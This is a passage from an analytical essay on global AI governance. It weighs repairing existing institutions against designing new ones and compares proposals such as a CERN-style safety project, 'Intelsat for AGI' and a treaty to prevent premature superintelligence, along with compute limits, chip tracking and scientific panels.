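Different dangers would require different changes to this condition. A bomb that was easy to make would require extremely effective policing, because anyone could use it. A weapon that gave a large advantage to whoever struck first would require agreement among a few powerful states. If a technology brought each user a small gain but gradually harmed everyone, as burning fossil fuels does, governments could punish offenders afterwards and tolerate some cheating.

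In the most demanding cases, almost any failure could be catastrophic. Bostrom imagines a pathogen so dangerous that a single malicious release could kill billions of people, and argues that every state would then need effective controls. If each of the UN's 193 members independently had a 99 percent chance of maintaining those controls, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 14 percent.

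Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt that governments could wait to act until a danger was obvious. Both superpowers accepted throughout the Cold War that nuclear war was a real threat, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to persuade one another, negotiate and set up new bodies, and by the time one reluctant state is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. After a clear warning, protection could be needed long before this process was complete.

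This is a good argument for preparing early, but it is conditional. Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. He treats it as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, without judging whether it outweighs their dangers. The argument also does not lead directly to a well-designed international body, since, as Bostrom acknowledges, a dominant superpower could in theory impose the necessary controls on everyone else.

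### The danger of too much strength

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very effective policing might involve. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, AI would check the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would take less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. He accepts that it could help despots suppress rebellion, and warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, people might be unable to try an alternative.

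Liberal critics argue that these dangers count against the plan even for someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes. A world state with such powers would have strong reasons to protect them by crushing dissent and holding back any technology that might enrich its rivals. States have killed enormous numbers of their own citizens, and the victims of a world state would have nowhere to flee. The critics add that a government able to solve a problem may not want to. Many national governments subsidise fossil fuels, although they could stop without anyone else's agreement. The critics would rather rely on rapid innovation, which might supply vaccines or better masks before someone released an engineered pathogen.

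Their doubts about motives are well founded and apply to any powerful new institution. Their confidence in innovation is less convincing, because a vaccine protects nobody until factories have made it and people have received it, while a pathogen may need only one release. The hypothesis also concerns technologies that ordinary defences fail to stop, so pointing to masks and vaccines does not refute it, though it may be a reason to think such technologies are rare.

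Nielsen shares the liberal worry but takes the hypothesis seriously. He contrasts it with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. He sees a continuum between the two. For most of his life he assumed that the world was friendly, but he now has doubts.

He therefore asks whether anyone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while protecting liberty at least as well as present rights do. He is encouraged that most surveillance systems have developed with little outside oversight, because this leaves many safeguards still to try. His question is a clear case of the ideal-institution approach, since it starts from what the job requires. It also shows that designers can treat limits on power as part of the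 design.

### Adding a body instead of changing one

A newly designed institution does not have to replace an existing one. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, suggest that when existing institutions cannot handle a problem, adding one may be easier than changing or dismantling them. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, takes up this suggestion and argues that building an institution for the purpose might also be quicker, cheaper and more effective than spending time and goodwill on restructuring an old one.

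Vetoes help explain why reforming an existing institution can be harder than founding a new one. Suppose each of the Security Council's five permanent members has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing to a Charter amendment. The chance that all five agree is 33 percent, while the chance that at least three agree, and could found a new body together, is 94 percent.

Oil-exporting and oil-importing countries have both taken this route, and neither group had to persuade the other. Exporters founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries in 1960, and importers founded the International Energy Agency in 1974, after an embargo drove up prices.

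However, the new body may lack the members it most needs. If the two permanent members that stay out are the United States and China, a body for governing AI will achieve little, however easily the other three set it up. Each new institution can also create more overlap and more opportunities for forum shopping, so it may increase capacity while reducing the authority of the institutions around it.

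Stix also worries about lock-in, because experts disagree too much about the future of AI to know what governance it will need. When something unexpected happens, governments often turn to existing institutions and legal texts because that is quicker than creating new ones, so careless design can do damage for decades.

Stix's main example was a possible European AI agency, which the European Parliament had called for in 2017 and 2019. She thought the agency was likely enough to be created, and far enough off, that researchers could influence its structure. In 2024 the European Commission instead set up an AI Office within its own administration. This gave the European Union a new specialist body without a new organisation, a compromise that can be easy to miss when adding institutions is contrasted with changing existing ones.

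### The same governments would run the new body

The main objection to redesign is that governments that withhold money from present institutions, ignore inconvenient rules and protect their own companies would probably do the same in a new institution.

Roberts and colleagues develop this objection for AI by distinguishing two sources of failure. First-order cooperation problems arise because there is no world government to enforce promises, and they are severe for AI because states see it as a source of economic and military advantage. For example, the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and a Chinese delegate told the Security Council in 2023 that such controls were harming the prospects for cooperation. Second-order problems arise within international institutions, many of which have outdated procedures, overlapping mandates and more members than their founders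 planned for.

The paper favors strengthening the existing, weak regime complex over founding new central institutions. A central AI agency would need unprecedented powers, including access to companies' private work, and the companies would have strong commercial reasons to influence it. Its mandate might also become outdated quickly. The usual models for such an agency began in easier conditions. The UN's climate science panel, for example, could build on decades of cooperation between scientists. Even the IAEA gained substantial powers only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

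A looser system allows work to continue in one forum when rivalry blocks it in another. Roberts and colleagues cite climate policy, where governments spent decades seeking a central agreement. After the failed Copenhagen conference of 2009, governments put more effort into encouraging action by local governments and companies as well as states. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some participants break their promises, and that AI is more exposed than climate to rivalry between states.

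Later events partly support this analysis. Roberts and colleagues saw only a slim chance that governments would found several new AI institutions through a strong democratic procedure. The General Assembly created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue the following year, so governments could create new bodies, but only weak ones.

The distinction between the two sources of failure also limits the objection. A new institution might avoid outdated procedures, although it could add to the overlap. Rivalry between members would affect new and repaired institutions alike, since a government that refuses to let a new agency inspect its companies will presumably refuse an old agency too. Rivalry therefore favours repair only when the repair requires less of governments than the new institution would.

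Governments also behave differently under different rules. Under the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a government that lost a dispute could block the ruling. From 1995, many of the same governments accepted rulings from the World Trade Organization that they could not block alone. The new system worked for more than two decades. Then the United States refused to approve new members of the appeals body, which became unable to hear new cases in December 2019. The better design changed what governments did, but a powerful state could still disable it.

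### Copied forms and overloaded bodies

A new institution can also look much stronger than it is. In *Building State Capability* (2017), the development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock study why many governments in poorer countries still struggle to carry out policies after decades of reform.

One cause is isomorphic mimicry, in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without acquiring its abilities. Some harmless snakes deter predators by looking like venomous ones. Similarly, a government can please foreign donors by setting up an anti-corruption agency with excellent laws, even if the agency never prosecutes anyone important.

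The other cause is premature load bearing, giving an organisation demanding tasks before it can carry them out. A new customs office, for instance, might have to apply complicated rules while traders are offering bribes. If the staff cannot cope, they may start making private deals, and the office becomes weaker than it would have been with a simpler job.

An international AI agency could suffer from both. It might have a governing board, a headquarters and a statute copied from the IAEA, and governments could point to these as proof that they had acted. If governments also told it to inspect every major developer in its first year, it would probably fail, and opponents would cite the failure as evidence that inspection does not work.

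Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend starting with problems that local people want to solve, trying out solutions, learning quickly from the results and involving many people. Their evidence comes from national governments, so it applies to international bodies only by analogy. It also counts more heavily against copying institutions than against designing them. Someone who worked out from scratch what AI inspectors need to do would have less reason to copy the IAEA, and could plan for a new agency to take on its tasks gradually. Existing institutions can fake reform too, by publishing a new strategy without changing what they do.

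### Flawed officials and flawless designers

In *Shall Justice Prevail?*, Specian (2022) objects to an often unnoticed assumption in plans for reform, that a benevolent ruler will simply do the right thing. He is replying to philosophers who want fairer institutions for producing and spreading knowledge, including universities, schools and news media. These reformers want to change institutions because they expect scientists and journalists to respond to incentives. Yet they may overlook that politicians and voters also respond to incentives, many of which come from the institutions in need of reform.

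Specian argues that a reform needs people who know how to carry it out, have reasons to do so and are organised well enough to succeed. Even simple reforms often fail this test. Many experts regard a carbon tax as an efficient response to climate change, but he considers it politically hopeless. Combining several reforms is harder still, because the effects are harder to predict, the plan is harder to explain, supporters have to agree on more, and existing problems continue during the delay. He concludes that piecemeal reform is "pretty much" all that reformers have.

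He concedes that a partial reform can backfire, which is the problem of the second best again. For example, giving more people internet access may spread false information if they have not learned to recognise it.

Specian's complaint is strongest against plans addressed to "the international community", as if it were united and well-intentioned. It is weaker against Dafoe's version of ideal governance, which requires that powerful governments and companies have reason to accept the result. Marginal reforms also need someone who wants them. Because Specian mainly objects to large packages, he could consistently support a new institution with a single clear task.

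### Accepting the diagnosis and choosing partial solutions

Nielsen agrees with Bostrom that present institutions are too weak, yet he works on partial solutions. He describes a "safety loop", in which people notice the harm a technology does and respond by making it safer. The loop works quickly when customers suffer immediate, visible harm. For example, three aircraft of the first commercial jet airliner model, the de Havilland Comet, crashed in its first year of service. Sales never recovered, and other manufacturers studied the accidents and built safer aircraft.

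The loop works badly when harm is slow, hard to measure or spread across many people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to chemicals called CFCs. This solved the visible problem but damaged the ozone layer, as scientists discovered decades later. Customers had no reason to demand a change, and governments had to agree on one through the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, helped them. It had begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier and stood to profit from selling them.

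Nielsen argues that people in these cases responded more effectively the worse they expected the threat to be. He is less hopeful about AI far more capable than humans, because experts disagree about the danger and some companies have a financial interest in casting doubt on it. He writes that the world "desperately" needs institutions that supply more safety. Even so, he chooses "partial solutions and incremental progress", because he thinks complete solutions grow out of such work.

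One of his suggestions is to tax AI companies for the harm their products do to others, starting with narrow categories such as security flaws. Setting the rate would be difficult. The US government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and more than $200 under Biden, and harm from AI is harder to measure.

He also discusses ways to improve the screening of DNA orders. Companies could check encrypted orders, so that a central screening service would not learn its customers' secrets. They could also keep encrypted records, which investigators could open only with permission from an independent authority, for example after an outbreak. A few companies could adopt these measures without waiting for a treaty.

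But it is unclear how much safety each improvement would add. If dangerous orders were spread evenly among suppliers, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 80 to 90 percent would halve the number of dangerous orders that escaped screening. If malicious customers looked for a supplier that did not screen, such increases might achieve very little until almost every supplier screened. The choice between repair and redesign often depends on which pattern applies.

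### When small gains are worth nothing

Suppose the institutions governing a technology score 15 out of 100 for governing capacity. Repairing them takes two years and has a 90 percent chance of adding 5 points. Redesigning them has a 5 percent chance of adding 50 points and otherwise changes nothing.

If each point brings the same benefit, a repair is better than a redesign, because it adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points on average and a redesign adds 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. But if there is no benefit until governing capacity reaches 60, a single repair brings no benefit, because it leaves the institutions at 20. Reaching 60 would take nine successful repairs or one successful redesign.

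| | Every point helps equally | Nothing helps below 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **One repair (2 years)** | 4.5 points on average | No benefit |
| **Nine repairs (18 years)** | 40.5 points on average | 39% chance of reaching 60 |
| **One redesign** | 2.5 points on average | 5% chance of reaching 65 |

The threshold makes a single repair useless, but redesign is still not the better plan. The chance that nine repairs in a row all succeed is 39 percent, nearly eight times the redesign's chance of success. If reformers can try again after a failure, they have time for twelve attempts in 24 years, and the chance that at least nine succeed is 97 percent.

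The case for redesign also depends on a deadline. If a catastrophe is likely within ten years, reformers have time for only five repairs, which would bring governing capacity to 40 at most. Redesign is then the only chance of reaching 60, provided that reformers can complete it in that time. Many disagreements about weak institutions may be about thresholds and deadlines. Two people can agree about every fault of the present system and still recommend different approaches because one expects dangerous technology in 2030 and the other in 2060.

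Reformers rarely know where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 15 and 100, a repair raises the chance of having passed it by 5.3 percentage points on average, and a redesign by 2.9. This is the same ratio as when every point helps equally. To favor redesign, a reformer therefore needs some reason to believe that the threshold is high, and not knowing where it is does not provide one.

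Bostrom gives such a reason for weapons that almost anyone could use. If one person in a million would use one to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. A programme that halved their number would save civilisation only if devastating it took between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. Bostrom thinks the number needed could be almost anything. There are about thirteen doublings between 1 and 8,000, and if the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of these doublings, the programme removes only about 8 percent of the risk. Bostrom's own estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

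Other risks respond better to partial measures. Each tonne of carbon left in the ground slightly reduces warming, which is one reason to be careful about using climate policy as a precedent for AI. Imperfect nuclear institutions have also been useful. Bostrom partly credits treaties and nonproliferation efforts with keeping the number of nuclear-armed states to nine, although the difficulty of making the materials also helped. AI probably poses both kinds of risk. A regulator that prevents some biased hiring decisions has done some good, but one that stops most thefts of a dangerous model may still fail because a single stolen copy can spread.

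The same example can be used to estimate the value of research into new designs. Suppose such research raises the chance of a successful redesign from 5 to 6 percent. If every point helps equally, the research is worth half a point, or one-ninth as much as a repair. If the threshold and the ten-year deadline apply, it increases the chance of preventing the catastrophe by a fifth. However, nobody has measured how much design research improves an institution's chances, so this step in the argument for design relies largely on plausible stories about how institutions begin.

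Mimicry could remove even that benefit. If a redesigned institution is half as capable as it looks, it adds 25 points instead of 50, and the total reaches only 40, which is below the threshold.

### Matching the approach to the weakness

A reformer can use different approaches for different faults in the same institution. In the table, favouring the ideal-institution approach means it helps to start by asking what the task requires, even if the answer is a modest change to an existing body.

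| Weakness | Approach it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | Usually marginal | More experts and better data improve estimates gradually, and governments give up little power. Design matters more when companies or armed forces keep the crucial facts secret. |
| **Capacity** | Usually marginal | Extra staff and money tend to help a little at a time, and a body that grows gradually is less likely to collapse under its tasks. The exception is a task that requires almost complete coverage. |
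| **Authority** | Usually ideal-institution | Founding rules often let those who would lose from a change block it, and a little more authority may achieve nothing. A new body still needs the consent of powerful states. |
| **Compliance** | Depends on the cause | Training and money help states that want to comply but cannot. When states gain by cheating, detection and penalties have to work together, so someone has to design them as a set. |
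| **Legitimacy** | Depends on the cause | If the membership or voting rules exclude people, small repairs may not satisfy them. If they object to how a body has behaved, it may recover their trust by behaving better, while a new body would have to earn trust from the beginning. |

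## Designs for new global governing bodies

New designs are most often needed where existing institutions have weak authority or weak compliance. Researchers have proposed many, from a shared laboratory for safety research to a treaty that would let its members use force against data centres.

Dafoe asked what the world would build if it could cooperate. He also described four kinds of independent body, each more powerful than the last, that might keep states from racing each other to develop AI.

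| Body | What it does | What it needs that the previous one lacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards agency** | Defines safe practice | (Starting point: experts, and states willing to use their definitions) |
| **Verifying body** | Also checks compliance and rules on breaches, after which states may impose sanctions | Inspectors, access to sites and records, and the right to give a ruling |
| **Enforcing body** | Also makes states comply | Means of coercion of its own |
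| **Controlling body** | Holds the dangerous technology itself | A monopoly on advanced AI, outside the control of the great powers |

In the earlier example of two states, a standards agency would define what counts as skipping the safeguard. A verifying body could catch cheats but would leave other states to punish them, which they might hesitate to do if the cheat was powerful. An enforcing body could impose the penalty itself if it had leverage over the cheat, such as control of the chip supply. Under a controlling body, neither state would have the technology, so neither could choose to skip the safeguard. Dafoe named this last model after the Atomic Development Authority, which was proposed in 1946.

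Dafoe thought a standards agency was feasible and "almost certainly worth pursuing". He mainly asked questions about the stronger bodies, such as whether great powers would give up enough power and how to stop a world body from becoming totalitarian. He expected cooperation to be easier when states fear the results of failure, trust each other, agree on what a deal should contain, can check compliance quickly, have time to react to cheating, and gain little from it. In 2018 he judged that AI did poorly on the last four. He was more hopeful about trust, because relations between China and the West were then fairly cooperative for rivals in an arms race.

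### From a list of tasks to a design

Another way to design an institution is to list the work that needs doing and then decide who should do it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists eight tasks. Four concern the technology: safety research, building agreement about risks and opportunities, developing advanced AI, and giving more people access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips.

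Ho and colleagues divided these tasks among four possible bodies. A commission would build scientific agreement. A governance organisation would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A partnership of governments and companies would bring advanced AI to societies that lack it, and an AI Safety Project would do research. Only the governance organisation clearly belongs among Dafoe's models, but the partnership could support its work, since access to advanced AI might persuade states to accept inspection.

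People who design institutions from scratch do not always give them much power. In February 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, and the Foresight Institute held a two-day contest to design institutions for transformative AI. Duettmann and Erkers (2024) report in *Designing Governance for Transformative AI* that judges considered how well each proposal would work, how realistic it was and how much good it could do. The $10,000 first prize went to a laboratory for technology that improves well-being. Two other teams won $5,000 each, one for a body that would convene representative samples of the world's population and the other for an institute that would simulate how people might react to advanced AI. None of the three would have authority over a government or an AI company.

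*International AI Institutions* (2023), a literature review, found 49 proposals for new AI institutions. Three designs show how much such proposals can differ.

Ho and colleagues propose an AI Safety Project modeled on the physics laboratory CERN. It would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models so they could work on making AI safer.

"Intelsat for AGI" is a proposal for an international project to develop the most powerful AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The proposal is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. The research organisation Forethought studied Intelsat's history in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) and set out the proposal in *What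 an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026).

The third design would ban the kind of system that Intelsat for AGI would build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a treaty drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty would stop everyone from developing superintelligence until people knew how to do so safely.

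### Who belongs and who votes

Ho and colleagues leave the Safety Project's membership and voting rules open. Each member state has one vote on CERN's governing council, a rule that states can accept more easily in particle physics than in a field where they fear one another's discoveries. The project would need AI companies as partners, because they own the models that its researchers would study.

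The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 and weighted each member's votes by its estimated use of the system. The United States began with about 60 percent of the votes. On fourteen kinds of important decision it also needed 12.5 percent from other members, so it had to persuade at least some Europeans. The permanent agreement that replaced these terms in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

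Intelsat for AGI would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the others are important to the supply of advanced chips. China could join later. Equity would determine votes. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the project's rules, and later members could buy the remaining 23 percent.

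A simple majority would settle ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

The founders' approval matters because companies could buy equity but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, and the 10 percent for rule-abiding countries also carried no votes, the United States would hold 52 of the 67 percentage points that carried votes, or 78 percent. It could then reach two-thirds alone, but would still need the approval of five of the other eight founders. Forethought's draft treaty text leaves out the requirement for founders' approval, and America's allies would be wise to insist on it.

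The superintelligence treaty would be open to every state but run by an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states could suggest amendments but not vote on them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that it reflects who has power over AI and that a small council can change the rules quickly.

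### What inspectors would check

The Safety Project would not inspect anyone. It would have difficulty getting access to the companies' best models, and Ho and colleagues also doubt that it is worth taking safety researchers away from those companies.

The other two designs limit training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. Intelsat for AGI would require its members to get approval for training above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and to let inspectors check that the new model could not do much to automate AI research. Forethought says little about how inspectors would find an undeclared training run.

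The superintelligence treaty sets its limit a thousand times lower, at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is slightly less than developers used for some near-frontier models in 2025. Anyone could train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. A training run between the two limits would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.

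To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which are widely used AI chips, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>.

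Larger hidden clusters are a more serious problem. Satellites can spot sites with more than 10,000 H100s by their size, heat and power lines. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether governments could find a site with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their figures, 1,000 chips would reach the prohibited level in 12 days and 100 chips in about four months. The treaty therefore also relies on sales records, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and members would offer whistleblowers asylum.

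Limits on computing also weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, it would fall a hundredfold in a little over four years. Sixteen chips could then train, in a week, a model as capable as one that needs 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP today. The treaty would therefore also ban research on more efficient training and better AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked, which would be far more intrusive than counting chips.

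The treaty concentrates on training because Scher and colleagues thought the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence by themselves. AI has improved greatly since then, so inspectors might now also have to watch how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues warn that this would be harder and might become impossible.

### What follows a breach

A state that stopped paying for the Safety Project would probably just lose its place. Breaches of the other two agreements could be much more serious, because they might give one state a decisive advantage over the rest.

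In Intelsat for AGI, countries that broke the rules would lose all trade related to AI. The design also includes safeguards for the other founders against the United States. Half of the project's computing power would be on American soil, but leaders of every founding country would have access to "kill switches" that could shut down the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that using a model would require the consent of two-thirds of the founders. These measures would help only if the United States could not disable the switches or copy a model first. Forethought's earlier study left open whether anyone could enforce commitments against a member with a decisive advantage.

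Under the superintelligence treaty, a state accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order an inspection, and the state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. Both would keep their own intelligence services and see everything the technical body collected. This might reveal a large violation, but it would not force the other country to admit inspectors.

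If sanctions and other pressure failed, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. The treaty would permit these actions against states that had never joined, and members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review each action afterwards, although a consensus rule would presumably let the United States or China block a finding against itself. The threat of force might deter a small state, but using force between nuclear powers could start a catastrophic war. The treaty would therefore depend heavily on states complying before force was needed.

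### How the agreements would begin and end

The Safety Project could start with a few willing governments. In 2023 Ho and colleagues thought a British taskforce might grow into a multilateral research effort. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which works with foreign counterparts but remains a national body.

Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies should start Intelsat for AGI by forming a coalition and then bargaining with the United States. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines chipmakers cannot currently replace. If present trends continued, the largest training run would cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, so even the United States might want to share the cost. The first agreement would be temporary, and members would negotiate a permanent one within five years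 of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments would not sign their treaty now, and describe six stages that could lead to it and continue after it takes effect. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and start tracking chips. They would then open secure channels, exchange confidential information about their most important AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. After testing verification methods, they would bring the full treaty into force. The last two stages would be to solve the problems that make superintelligence dangerous and then to build it. The incident channel that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but does not include exchanging information about AI systems.

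Deciding when the limits should end is harder. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specified conditions for ending altogether. A good condition would track the real danger, be easy to verify, leave states some freedom and have worked before. These aims conflict. A ten-year limit is easy to verify, but AI may still be dangerous when it expires. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments might not accept its judgement.

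Finke recommends a fixed period of limits and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify the conditions for safe development once the period ends. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about the time a rival outside the agreement would need to build a large data centre. Scher and colleagues want twelve months' notice, during which the departing state would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. A state that feared a rival would prefer Finke's rule, while the states remaining in the agreement would prefer the longer notice.

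### Capture by a tyrant or a majority

A dictator might try to seize a body strong enough to control AI. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse powers to centralise chips and monitor researchers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company developed a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Their proposed treaty would prevent this and give people time to build better institutions.

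This is a good answer to someone who would let the race continue. It is a weaker defence of the treaty's own rules, which let two governments decide what research the rest of the world may do. Adding council members would provide more checks, but each new member would also have a veto.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first AGI project might evolve into a world government, and that a temporary agreement among several countries is therefore better than a permanent one. Forethought hopes that members of a democratic coalition would restrain one another, since each would fear losing power to the rest.

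Temporary terms may be hard to replace, however. When the United States accepted them for Intelsat, its lead in satellite technology was widely expected to shrink. A country that led the development of AGI might expect its lead to grow, and so have much less reason to give up its majority. Forethought acknowledges that this could make the United States less willing to accept such terms.

If a new body gave each country one vote, states with a small share of the world's people could outvote the rest. Fixed voting shares avoid this but can leave most people with almost no say. Forethought describes its proposed group of founding countries as "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get meaningful international control. Giving other countries a share of the profits would make the arrangement fairer but would not let them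 stop a decision that endangered them.

### Refusal by the great powers

None of the stronger designs can work if the countries that lead in AI refuse to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, unless the two countries could enforce the pause worldwide.

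They expect leaders to change their minds once they understand the danger, because even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should be unacceptable. There is some precedent for this. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher, and that in the same era states came to accept international inspections they might otherwise have rejected. But fear alone does not produce trust, so two leaders who both feared superintelligence could still race, like the two states that skip the safeguard.

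Intelsat for AGI would require fewer concessions from the United States, which would keep a majority, and could begin without China. That makes it more feasible, but leaving China out could worsen the race, because a Chinese government that saw its rivals pooling chips and money to reach AGI first might speed up its own programme. Forethought lists racing and conflict among the risks of excluding China. It proposes offering countries that stop training frontier models cheap access to AI, a share of equity and a promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. To accept, China would have to trust that promise after giving up frontier training, its best means of enforcing it.

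Both designs also go against governments' preference for existing institutions. *International AI Institutions* notes that proposals modelled on organisations founded decades ago often overlook this preference.

### Slowness

Intelsat shows that setting up a new organisation need not take decades. The founders signed its first agreement two years after the United States passed a law committing itself to a global system, and the network reached every continent five years later. Forethought credits the speed to a strong American motive, a small number of negotiators and the decision to leave the hardest disagreements for a later agreement.

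Even two years may be too long for AI. At the rate METR reported in November 2026, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about a hundredfold in that time. The United States also needs its allies more now than it did in the 1960s, which gives them more bargaining power, so they may hold out for better terms.

Forethought argues for working out the details of an agreement now because having a draft ready would save time if some event suddenly made leaders want one. An agreement's rules can also allow quick changes after it takes effect. Under the superintelligence treaty, the head of the technical body could tighten the limits on training immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

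### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, examines whether one body should govern AI or several should share the work. A central body can have more political power, and it gives companies fewer chances to seek out the weakest rules. It also saves effort, which matters most to small states that cannot send experts to a dozen forums.

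The disadvantages of these designs are slowness, brittleness and a trade-off between power and wide membership, because fewer states will join a body that demands more of them. The UN's Global Dialogue includes every country but has no power, while Intelsat for AGI would have great power, with nine founders. The superintelligence treaty is designed to achieve both by having two states make the rules and press all others to follow them.

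Brittleness matters in a central body because governments may have to start again if the only AI agency fails or a powerful member paralyses it. A monopoly on developing AGI would have the same weakness, since one badly run project could make a mistake that no competitor could correct. Forethought accepts that risk because a monopoly could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it.

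Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body could be better than scattered ones if it covered a coherent set of problems. But they thought locking in a bad structure could be worse than having no central body. They advised watching whether existing institutions learned to coordinate before deciding to replace them.

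## Institutions for establishing facts and forecasts

Governments will not accept inspectors or limits on AI training if they doubt the danger these are meant to prevent. A leader who thinks superintelligence poses no real danger, for instance, would see only drawbacks in a treaty banning it. Some reformers therefore want to start by improving the institutions that establish facts and make forecasts.

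In the earlier example of two states, a joint agreement benefits both if *b*, the value of one safeguard to each state, is greater than 1.5. Suppose *b* is really 2, but each government's advisers have a 70 percent chance of estimating that it is above 1.5. If the two groups of advisers work independently, the chance that both governments will want the agreement is 49 percent. If both governments trust a single panel that is no more accurate than either group, the chance is 70 percent.

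The two states would also share the panel's mistakes. Suppose *b* is 1, so that the agreement would leave both states worse off, and advisers have a 30 percent chance of wrongly putting it above 1.5. Two separate teams would both make this mistake 9 percent of the time, while a shared panel would make it 30 percent of the time. A shared panel should therefore be more accurate than the advisers it replaces, or at least easy for outsiders to challenge.

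Better ways of judging evidence would also help people choose every other kind of institution, including inspectorates, but would not remove the temptation to cheat.

Incremental reformers try to improve scientific panels and give outside experts better access to AI companies. People who design institutions from scratch ask how a society without such panels should decide what to believe. Their proposals include betting markets, assemblies of randomly chosen citizens and AI systems that make forecasts.

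### Line-by-line approval of climate science

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, is the usual model for an international scientific panel. Its scientists review published research and write long reports, each with a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates must then agree on the summary's wording line by line, by consensus. The scientists attend and can refuse changes that contradict the full report.

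Governments approve the summaries of Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, which lets them weaken the text. In 2014 they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, which some delegates feared would affect climate negotiations. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read. But approval also has a benefit, because a government cannot easily dismiss a sentence it has approved.

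The procedure is also slow. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and a similar biodiversity panel's at three. Approval has become harder as climate change has become more politically divisive.

### Scientific panels on AI

Scientists who assess AI have more freedom. About 100 experts, including representatives nominated by 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations, wrote the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), published by Britain's science ministry, DSIT. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, had ultimate responsibility for the text of the interim version, DSIT's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). Such an arrangement is quick, but readers have to trust the chair. Bengio now also co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, so the two bodies are not entirely independent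 checks on each other.

The UN chose its panel through an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and the Secretary-General recommended 40. The General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Ukraine objected to a Russian member of the panel.

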